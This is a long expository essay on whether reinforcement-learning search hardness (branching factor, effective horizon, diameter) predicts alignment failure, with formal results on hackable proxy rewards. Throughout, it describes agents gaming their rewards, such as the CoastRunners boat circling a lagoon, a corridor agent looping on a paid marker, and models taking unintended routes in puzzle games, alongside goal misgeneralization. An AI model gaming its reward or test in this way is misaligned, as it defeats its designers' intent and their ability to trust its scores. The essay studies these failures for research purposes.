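# Hardness for Search and Hardness for Alignment: Does One Predict the Other?

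## What do "hard to search" and "hard to align" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a numerical score, and a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to raise it. This can go wrong in two ways. The agent may never find behaviour that scores well, because there are too many possibilities to try. *Search hardness* is the amount of exploration or computation the agent needs to find such behaviour. The agent may also become competent but do something other than what the designer intended, which is an *alignment failure*. Engineers can often roughly estimate search hardness from the task before training, but they tend to discover alignment failures afterwards, so it would be useful if search hardness predicted alignment failure.

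Exhaustive search is infeasible in the board game Go, which has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). But Go's winning condition is exact. The paper's program, AlphaGo, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and winning was all anyone wanted from it.

The video game CoastRunners, a boat race, is far easier to play, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. This earned it scores on average 20 percent higher than human players' without completing the course.

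### The environment and its two rewards

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or *environment* for short. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a distribution over starting states, and a numerical reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

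A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. The value of a policy, $J_R(\pi)$, is its average return under the reward $R$. Training is a search for a policy with a high value.

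Whether a policy has a high value depends on the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) holds the states, actions and transitions fixed and compares different rewards. The *intended reward* $R$ is the scoring that would capture what the designer wants, and usually nobody writes it down. The *proxy reward* $\tilde{R}$ is the scoring that the designer actually uses to train or test the system. The two coincide in Go but differ in CoastRunners, where the boat can earn a high score by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

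A toy corridor illustrates the notation. It has nine cells, and the agent starts in cell 5 and steps left or right for at most ten steps. A coin lies in cell 9, at the right end. Touching the coin earns one point and ends the episode. The policy "always step right" collects it in four steps, so the policy's value (with $\gamma = 1$) is 1, the best possible.

### Four ways to size a task

The *branching factor* $b$ is the average number of actions available at each step. It is two in the corridor, about 35 in chess, and about 250 in Go. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, which is ten in the corridor. There are roughly $b^T$ possible sequences of actions, or 1,024 for the corridor and a number with about 360 digits for Go. In software tasks, a "step" is hard to define, so researchers tend to use the size of the code or the time a person would need instead of a step count.

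*State-space size* is the number of distinct states the agent can reach. It can be small even when the tree of action sequences is large, because many sequences lead to the same state. In the corridor, for example, 1,024 sequences reach only nine cells.

*Description length* is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that specifies an environment, a goal or a policy. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which *Algorithmic information theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) introduces as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. Go has a short rulebook but a huge game tree, so description length and $b^T$ can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders.

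These numbers are easy-to-compute proxies for search hardness. A more direct measure is *sample complexity*, which *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines as the smallest number of steps of experience after which a learning algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. The paper refines this with the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively to find the best next action if it uses random play to evaluate what comes after.

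### Three failures in one corridor

Suppose every training episode began in cell 5, and the agent learned what to do only in cells 5 to 8. If it starts in cell 2, it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until its ten steps run out, and it earns nothing. This is a *capability failure*, meaning the system fails because it cannot do the task, not because it pursues a different goal.

Now let the designer try to help. Worried that the coin is too far away, the designer paints a marker on cell 7 and pays one point for every entry into that cell, and nothing for the coin. Walking straight to the coin earns one point, and then the episode is over. Stepping on and off the marker earns five, the most that ten steps allow, and the agent never touches the coin. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal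 specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and the marker agent fits exactly. Skalse and colleagues give the idea a formal version. Two rewards are *hackable* if some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the value under one and lowers it under the other:

$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) < J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

In the corridor, switching from the straight walk to the marker loop raises the proxy value from 1 to 5 and lowers the intended value from 1 to 0.

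The word "specification" covers more than the reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that game a training signal from systems that break a constraint the developers took for granted, as the corridor agent would if a bug let it walk through a wall. Unexpected solutions can also be desirable. Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in this category because, although it astonished Go experts, the specification was right.

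"Reward hacking" is a common synonym for specification gaming, but some researchers distinguish the two. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and studies "deployment-time specification gaming" separately, although the same behaviour can occur at either stage.

In the remaining failure, the reward is correct. The agent gets one point for the coin and nothing else. In every training episode, though, the coin is in cell 9, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" require the same moves and earn the same return, and training favours neither. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*, meaning that two goals have the same optimal policies under every training condition. If the coin is in cell 2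 instead, an agent that learned "go right" goes to the right-hand end and stays there, with a return of zero.

This is *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed it in the video game CoinRun with a coin much like this one. They say that it occurs when a policy earns low reward in a new setting while its behaviour still looks goal-directed. To make "looks goal-directed" precise, they ask whether the agent's path is better explained by a model of an agent steering towards some goal or by a model of a mechanical device following a fixed rule. In a small gridworld, this test gave a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and a policy that got stuck a probability of 0.07. So the definition separates the two failures in a world small enough to compute, though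 Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger ones.

We can distinguish gaming from misgeneralization by how a system scores on the designer's own reward. A system that games its specification scores well, while one that misgeneralizes scores badly once conditions change. For example, the marker agent collects five points and the wall agent collects none.

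All of these cases used the same corridor, with a branching factor of two and a horizon of ten. Only the starting cell, the reward or the position of the coin changed. The example is made up, so it shows that real environments could behave this way but not how often they do.

### "Cannot" and "does not"

Harder search means more capability failures, more or less by definition. Counting low scores will therefore show that search hardness "predicts failure" even if it has no bearing on alignment. A test of the relationship has to separate capability failures from alignment failures before counting them, and the two are harder to separate than the corridor example suggests.

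*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out: the system must be able to carry out the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose the coin in cell 2 lies behind a gap that the agent never learned to jump, and the agent walks to the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization because the agent's reward is low and its behaviour is purposeful, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Such borderline cases should become more common as tasks get harder, because systems will be unable to achieve more of the intended goals. Whether goal misgeneralization correlates with search hardness could therefore depend on the definition used.

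The distinction affects how much harm a failure can do, as well as how we classify it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included past reward. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

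In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed a working test for misalignment in language models. A model counts as capable of a task if clever prompting or a little extra training can get it to do the task. It is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of producing A and of recognising when the user wants A. They applied this test to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex wrote worse code after three examples containing subtle bugs than after three clean examples. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

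The buggy examples may have disrupted the model's ability to write correct code, which would make this a capability failure after all. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of poor code. But part of the diagnosis rests on a plausible assumption they did not test, that light training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction.

Another way to sort failures looks only at consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

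$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is error that recurs in the same direction, and variance is error that changes from run to run. In tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This suggests that many failures on long tasks come from incoherence rather than from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, bias isn't the same as misalignment, since a model can make the same arithmetic mistake every time without having a hidden goal.

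Better capabilities don't automatically improve alignment, either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

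### Three versions of the claim

"Search hardness doesn't predict alignment failure" can mean several things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The *independence claim* is the boldest. It holds that search measures carry no information about alignment failure. Once capability failures are excluded, knowing a task's branching factor or horizon should not change anyone's estimate of whether the system will game its specification or learn the wrong goal. The claim is about failure rates, so one small environment with failures or one vast environment without them does not prove it. A steady rise or fall in those rates as search gets harder would refute it.

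The *weak-prediction claim* allows a trend with many exceptions, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some reason to take it seriously. The paper measures the *hack rate*, the share of runs in which a model uses an unintended route that the experimenters can detect, in three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with difficulty. But the games were made harder in different ways. The experimenters added disks to Tower of Hanoi, which lengthens the solution, and allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, which shortens the episode. A rise in Wordle's hack rate therefore can't be an effect of longer horizons.

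The *conditional claim* is that search measures predict alignment failure only in combination with facts about the proxy, the training data or the learner. Skalse and colleagues give a small example of how much the proxy alone can matter. A robot can clean any selection of three rooms, so it has the same eight policies to choose from whatever the proxy, and its owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy gives equal value to the attic and the bedroom and none to the third room, no change of policy that raises the proxy value can lower the true one. If the proxy gives value only to the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning both of the other rooms, but leaves the owner worse off.

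*Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that an ordinary baseline policy visits. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) looks at how often the training data includes situations where pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, such as a corridor with the coin away from the wall. The learner also matters because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a worse one would miss.

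The conditional claim can become trivial. If the proxy, the data and the learner together determined the rate of alignment failure, search measures would add nothing to the prediction, and the independence claim would effectively be right. The conditional claim differs from the independence claim only if some cases match on the proxy, data and learner but differ in both search hardness and the rate of alignment failure.

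## How is search hardness measured, and what does it predict?

The simplest measures of search hardness are raw counts such as the branching factor and the number of states. The table gives rough figures for three puzzles and two board games. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four tray with one empty space. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares.

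| Problem | Branching factor | Typical length | Move sequences of that length | Distinct positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 2.1 | 53 | $10^{17}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Rubik's Cube | 13 | 18 | $10^{20}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Sokoban | 12 | 260 | $10^{280}$ | up to $10^{98}$ |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | $10^{123}$ | $10^{44}$ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | $10^{360}$ | $10^{170}$ |

For the 15-puzzle and the cube, the length is for a typical shortest solution, and the branching factor excludes moves that undo the previous one. The Sokoban figures count pushes on the game's standard levels.

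These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. If a game of Go lasts 211 moves instead of 150, its tree grows from about $10^{360}$ sequences to about $10^{505}$. A problem with fewer positions can also have a larger tree. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, against $10^{44}$ for chess, but its tree is larger, at about $10^{144}$, because the dice multiply the possible continuations.

More importantly, the counts leave out the structure that makes a search easy or hard. The cube and Sokoban have nearly the same branching factor, but a player can undo any turn of the cube, while a Sokoban box pushed into a corner stays there. The player may discover a hundred pushes later that the level was already lost. Many people also solve the cube with a memorised routine, which takes more moves than necessary but involves searching almost none of the cube's positions.

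### The worst case

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts with less than a chess program does, because nobody gives it the rules. It learns what an action does by taking it. Laidlaw and colleagues work out how bad this can get in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose there are $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode. Then one algorithm can solve every such environment with a sample complexity of

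$$N \le T \lceil A^T/2 \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Conversely, for any algorithm there is some environment in which it needs at least $T(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1)$ steps.

The upper limit comes from brute force. In a deterministic environment, the agent needs only one good sequence of actions out of $A^T$. If it tries a random half of them, it has at least an even chance of finding a best one, and each try takes $T$ steps.

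A problem that works like a combination lock illustrates the lower limit. One sequence of actions gives a reward of 1 on its last step, and every other sequence gives no reward. A failed attempt rules out only that sequence, so even a very clever algorithm has to try about half of the sequences on average.

Most environments are easier to search than this worst case. The nine-cell corridor from the previous section has two actions and ten-step episodes, so the worst-case bound is 5,120 steps. But 232 of its 1,024 action sequences reach the coin, so an agent that moves at random has a better-than-even chance of reaching it within three episodes, or at most thirty steps.

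### Looking ahead with random play

A useful measure should distinguish a corridor from a lock. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a measure based on the surprising fact that, in many environments, an agent can learn to act optimally by watching what happens when it acts randomly.

The relevant quantity is the *Q-value* of an action, which is the average return if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy. If that policy is to move at random, an agent in the corridor reaches the coin 34 percent of the time after first stepping right and 11 percent of the time after first stepping left. Random play usually misses the coin, but comparing the two percentages is enough to identify the better first step.

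The algorithm GORP (for "Greedy Over Random Policy") turns this into a procedure with two settings, a lookahead $k$ and a number of trials $m$:

1. At the current step of the episode, list every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. There are $A^k$ of them.
2. For each sequence, play $m$ episodes. In each one, repeat the actions already chosen for earlier steps, take the $k$ actions, and then act at random until the episode ends.
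3. Average the reward that each sequence led to over its $m$ episodes.
4. Keep only the opening action of the best sequence, and move on to the next step.

GORP does this once for each of the $T$ steps, with $A^k m$ episodes each time, and every episode lasts $T$ steps. The total is $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience, which is the same as $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. Now let $m_k$ be the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead $k$ (or infinity if no number is enough). The effective horizon is

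$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right),$$

and GORP's sample complexity with the best settings is $T^2 A^H$. The exponent is now $H$, where the worst-case bound had the full horizon $T$.

The two settings can partly substitute for each other. A longer lookahead multiplies the sequences to try, while a short one may need many trials to tell a good action from a bad one. Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise for environments without negative rewards. If a lookahead of $k$ is deep enough for the greedy choice to be optimal, then

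$$H_k \le k + \max \log_A \frac{Q^k V^*}{(\Delta^k)^2} + \log_A \left( 6 \log (2TA^k) \right).$$

Here $H_k$ is $k + \log_A m_k$, $Q^k$ is the value of an action estimated by $k$-step lookahead and random play, $V^*$ is the best return still available, and $\Delta^k$ is the gap between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over the actions and states along optimal play. GORP needs more trials when this gap is smaller.

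In the combination lock, random play completes the combination with probability $1/A^{T-1}$ after a correct first action, and never after a wrong one. So $Q^1$ and $\Delta^1$ are both $1/A^{T-1}$, $V^*$ is 1, and the fraction is $A^{T-1}$. If we ignore the small logarithmic term, the bound on the effective horizon is $T$, which is no better than the worst case.

If every correct action instead gives an immediate reward of 1, the gap is at least 1, the best return is $T$, and the bound falls to roughly $1 + \log_A T$. The bound stays the same even if all the reward arrives at the end of the episode, because GORP runs every episode to the end and counts the whole return. So a long delay before the reward doesn't by itself make an environment hard.

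Laidlaw and colleagues also work through the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. With three actions, the worst case is more than $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but two standard learning algorithms each solved the game in under 1.5 million. The formula above gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2, and a more careful calculation lowers the bound to 8.1, for which $T^2 A^H$ is about 18 million. That is more than ten times what the algorithms needed, compared with about $10^{19}$ times for the worst case.

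Longer versions of Freeway are not always harder. One step of lookahead is enough in versions of up to 70 steps. The 100-step version needs 39 steps of lookahead, but the 200-step version needs three.

### Five bounds and 155 environments

Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE to test whether these measures predict real learning. It contains 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 33 simple gridworlds from MiniGrid, and 55 levels from Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Procgen includes CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization. For each environment, a program visited every reachable state and recorded the result of every action, which let the researchers calculate the measures directly or bound them closely.

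They then trained two widely used algorithms on each environment for up to five million steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes a neural network more likely to choose actions that turned out better than expected, and DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

Besides the worst case and the effective horizon, the comparison included three bounds from earlier theory. The UCB bound (for "upper confidence bound") applies to agents that seek out whatever they have not yet tried. It is the number of states $S$ times the number of actions times the horizon. The *covering length* $L$ is the number of random episodes needed for a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. The *effective planning window* $W$ is how far ahead an agent must plan if it ignores all reward beyond that point.

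| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO | Solved vs. unsolved, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $T\lceil A^T/2 \rceil$ | 0.24 | 0.15 | $7.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.57 |
| UCB | $SAT$ | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Covering length | $TL$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | $6.3 \times 10^{6}$ | 0.78 |
| Effective planning window | $T^2A^W$ | 0.69 | 0.58 | $1.1 \times 10^{5}$ | 0.78 |
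| Effective horizon | $T^2A^H$ | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 0.92 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the bound orders the environments exactly by their actual learning times, and 0 means no relationship. The last column is the probability that a bound ranks a randomly chosen environment that PPO solved as easier than one it did not solve, so 0.5 is chance level.

The worst-case bound uses only the number of actions and the horizon, and at 0.57 it is barely above chance at predicting which environments PPO will solve. The UCB bound also uses the number of states. It gets the scale about right, typically within a factor of 20, but still ranks the environments mostly in the wrong order. Raw counts are therefore a poor guide even to learning speed, which they ought to predict best.

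The ten-step versions of the Atari games Bank Heist and Centipede show why. Both have 18 actions, so their worst-case bounds are identical, and both have millions of states. But the calculated bound on the effective horizon is 3.5 for Bank Heist and 10 for Centipede. With 18 actions, that difference makes the predicted learning time more than 100 million times longer for Centipede.

The effective horizon's correlation of 0.81 with PPO's learning times is about as high as one could hope for, since DQN's learning times have a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. The effective horizon therefore predicts how long PPO will take about as well as running another learning algorithm does.

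The idea behind GORP is to choose the action that would do best on average if all later actions were random. This is optimal, with no further lookahead, in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO solved 77 percent of those environments but only 29 percent of the rest.

The evidence has two limitations. The rank correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm solved, so they leave out the hardest ones, though the last column of the table includes them. The games are also very short. Most of the Atari versions allow two actions per second and last between 10 and 200 steps, because longer versions have too many states to list. Testing on short games may make the theory look more accurate than it would on longer ones. In Breakout, an Atari game about knocking out bricks with a ball, the required lookahead grows from one step in the 20-step version to 105 in the 200-step version.

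Full-length games are too big for their effective horizon to be calculated, so Laidlaw and colleagues ran GORP itself on seven of them. It outscored both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than the correlations, because nobody knows the effective horizon of those games.

### What the learner brings

The effective horizon's prediction is very inaccurate for the video game Pong. For a version lasting 30 steps, or 15 seconds, it predicts a sample complexity of roughly 5 billion steps. GORP needed over 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000.

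Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the neural networks learn once how to hit the ball and reuse the skill in every later rally. GORP can't do this because it learns each step of the episode separately. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with a limitation of GORP's measure of hardness, which assumes a learner that never applies what it learns in one state to a similar one.

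Pre-training can also change how hard an environment is for a learner. In 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies that had learned from recordings of human players or from other levels of the same game. To predict the effect, they replaced GORP's random play with play by the pre-trained policy and recalculated the effective horizon. The new figures tracked the change in PPO's learning time well, whereas the worst-case, UCB and planning-window bounds were unchanged because they don't depend on the starting policy. How hard an environment is therefore depends partly on the policy the learner starts with, and any figure for search hardness assumes one. This will matter for language models, which have learned a great deal before they are given a task.

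BRIDGE's other big simplification is that its environments are deterministic. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by giving every environment "sticky" actions, meaning that at each step there is a 25 percent chance that the previous action repeats. GORP solved only 26 of the 155 environments, because it memorises a fixed list of actions and the list stops working as soon as one of them is replaced by a repeat.

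Their replacement, SQIRL (for "shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning"), still explores at random. But it trains a neural network to estimate how well random play does from any state, so it can act sensibly in states it has never seen before. If more lookahead is necessary, it gets this by updating the estimates a few times, each time assuming the best action at the next step. The effective horizon needs a new definition too, one that doesn't mention GORP:

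$$\bar{H} = \min_k \left( k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2} \right),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap, in any state, between the value of the best action and that of the next best. Only values of $k$ for which the greedy choice is optimal count towards the minimum.

SQIRL solved 69 of the sticky environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. Its learning times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while PPO's and DQN's learning times had a correlation of only 0.48 with each other.

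This supports the idea that deep reinforcement learning works when shallow lookahead plus random play is enough. But it only compares two algorithms' results, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to search for good values of $k$ and $m$ separately in each environment. An engineer could not have predicted SQIRL's success from the environment in advance.

### Reaching states and judging actions

The effective horizon is one of many candidate measures of hardness. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) surveys the older ones and divides hardness into two parts. *Visitation complexity* is the difficulty of reaching all the states, and *estimation complexity* is the difficulty of working out a good policy from imperfect knowledge of what each action leads to in each state.

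The best-known measure of visitation complexity is the *diameter*,

$$D = \max_{s_1 \neq s_2} \min_{\pi} T^{\pi}_{s_1 \to s_2},$$

where $T^{\pi}_{s_1 \to s_2}$ is the average number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$. In words, it is the travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, for an agent that takes the best route. If the corridor agent could walk up and down without the episode ending, the diameter would be eight, the distance from one end to the other.

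Measures of estimation complexity are based on values instead. The *sub-optimality gap* of an action is the return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Small gaps make the best action hard to identify. But they also mean that a wrong action loses little return, so the same environment may be easy if a nearly optimal policy is enough. Whether an environment counts as hard therefore depends on the standard of success. BRIDGE used a strict standard that required algorithms to reach exactly the optimal return.

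Another value-based measure, the *environmental value norm*, is the largest spread in next-state value that any single action can produce. It is zero in every deterministic environment. All 155 environments in BRIDGE are deterministic, so by this measure they would be equally easy, including the ones that neither PPO nor DQN could solve.

Conserva and Rauber show that the two parts of hardness can move in opposite directions. In an empty gridworld, they gradually raised the probability that the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. Reaching any particular state deliberately became much harder, so the diameter rose sharply. But the agent's choices also mattered less, so the value norm fell. They compared both measures with a well-tuned agent's *regret*, the reward it loses by not acting optimally while it learns. Regret rose, though less sharply than the diameter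 suggested.

The learner matters here too. Conserva and Rauber tested several algorithms on sets of 20 environments and scored their regret on a scale where lower is better. One set had these random replacements and another did not. Q-learning, a simple method that updates its value estimates after each step, averaged 0.85 with the replacements and 0.38 without them. UCRL2, which builds a model of the environment and explores it deliberately, averaged 0.17 with them and 0.28 without. The comparison is loose because the two sets contained different environments, but Q-learning did worse on the set with replacements and UCRL2 did worse on the set without them.

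Conserva and Rauber call a hardness measure *complete* if a near-optimal learner always needs more experience (or incurs more regret, if that is the criterion) in environments that score higher on it. They know of no complete measure that applies generally and is practical to compute. The closest is the *gap-visitation complexity*, which gives most weight to states that are hard to reach and where the best action is hard to identify. But it works only for episodes of fixed length, and there is no efficient way to calculate it.

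### Which reward the measures use

The diameter's formula contains no reward, so the diameter would still be eight if the coin were in the middle of the corridor or if there were no coin. Three of the five bounds that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on BRIDGE also don't depend on reward. These are the worst case, the UCB bound and the covering length, which depend only on states, actions, transitions and the horizon.

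That matters even for predicting learning speed, as a further experiment in the BRIDGE paper shows. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 variants of the 33 gridworlds by adding small bonuses for moving towards the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They used *potential-based reward shaping*, which keeps the optimal policy the same. The bonuses changed how quickly PPO and DQN learned, but the three bounds without a reward term did not change, so their correlation with the change in learning speed was zero.

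The effective horizon and the effective planning window do depend on the reward, and both partly predicted the effect. The effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the change in PPO's learning time and 0.35 with the change in DQN's. For the planning window, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues call the effective horizon accurate here, which seems generous for correlations of this size, especially since the planning window's correlation for DQN was twice as high.

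Both measures use whatever reward the environment supplies. With the marker reward from the previous section, the corridor's worst-case bound is still 5,120 steps, but GORP's averages change. If the agent first steps right and then plays at random, it enters the marked cell about 1.55 times on average, compared with 0.58 times if it first steps left. So stepping towards the marker gets the higher average, just as stepping towards the coin did, and the effective horizon can be calculated without knowing that the designer wanted the coin.

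## Can a measure that sees only one reward detect a wrong one?

None of the search measures in the previous section depends on the intended reward, so no combination of them can determine how much harm a proxy will do.

### One search problem, two intended rewards

Take any environment and any proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ that values some policies more than others. Let $\tilde{\pi}$ be a policy with the highest possible value under the proxy. If the intended reward is $R$, the loss from adopting this policy is

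$$L(R) = \frac{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\tilde{\pi})}{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)}.$$

The loss is 0 if $\tilde{\pi}$ is the best policy by the designer's own standard, and 1 if it is the worst. The proof has four steps:

1. A search measure is a function of the environment and the proxy.
2. If the intended reward is $\tilde{R}$ itself, then $\tilde{\pi}$ is the best policy, and the loss is 0.
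3. If the intended reward is $-\tilde{R}$, the ranking of policies reverses. Now $\tilde{\pi}$ is the worst policy, and the loss is 1.
4. The environment and the proxy are the same in both cases, so every search measure is too. No rule that turns search measures into a predicted loss can be right both times.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among ten actions, and the proxy gives one point for action 1, two for action 2, and so on up to ten. The agent learns to pick action 10. The branching factor is ten, the horizon is one, and the worst-case bound is five steps of experience. The effective horizon is 1, because trying each action once shows which has the highest proxy reward.

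The search measures are the same whether the designer's values match the proxy or reverse it. If they match, nothing is lost. If they are reversed, running from ten points for action 1 down to one point for action 10, the agent has picked the worst action available.

The argument doesn't need a proxy that is the exact opposite of the true reward. This matters because, as *Correlated Proxies* points out, minus the true reward was never a reasonable proxy, so a bad result from optimising it is arguably not reward hacking. Suppose instead that the proxy matches what the designer wants on actions 1 to 9, but leaves out a side effect that makes action 10 worthless. A designer who checked only the first nine actions would find nothing wrong, and the loss would still be total.

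| Intended reward | Worth of action 10 | Best available | Loss | Correlation with proxy | Angle to proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the proxy | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| Same, but action 10 is worth 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.98 | 11° |
| Same, but action 10 is worth 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 | 63° |
| Reversed | 1 | 10 | 1 | −1 | 180° |

The last two columns compare the intended reward with the proxy, weighting all ten actions equally. Unlike the search measures, they change from row to row.

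Calculating search hardness for the intended reward as well wouldn't help. Each of the four intended rewards is equally easy to optimise on its own, so they all have an effective horizon of 1. The loss depends on how the two rewards relate, which separate difficulty scores don't capture.

The proof is close to a tautology, since a number can't depend on information that wasn't used to compute it. But it implies that if search hardness predicts alignment failure, it must do so through something that links environments to the quality of their proxies.

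### Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

Several theories treat misalignment as a relation between two rewards. One is based on the hackable pairs of Skalse and colleagues, in which some change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. Hackability is easy to rule out if either reward is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

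Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only ways if the agent may choose any stochastic policy, meaning one that can pick actions at random. Their abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.

Their cleaning robot shows that allowing random choices can make an unhackable proxy hackable. The proxy paid one point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the equally valuable kitchen, and it was unhackable when the robot had to choose a definite set of rooms. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability one half, its average proxy value is 0.5 and its average intended value is 1.5. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy value rises to 1 and the intended value falls to 1.

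The general argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can flip a biased coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose two nontrivial rewards are unhackable. Then they share a best policy and a worst policy. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the value under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum.

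Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same value as a coin with some bias $\alpha$ under one reward and a coin with bias $\beta$ under the other. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a coin with bias halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

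Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state and so can't use the result of an earlier coin flip. It also holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

The theorem makes no assumption about how actions change the state, so it applies to a nine-cell corridor and to any larger finite environment. Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so search hardness does not help predict whether a proxy is hackable.

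The result depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that visit states and actions at different rates, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the optimal policy for the current proxy and a reference policy. Two rewards then form a hackable pair only if they rank those policies in opposite orders.

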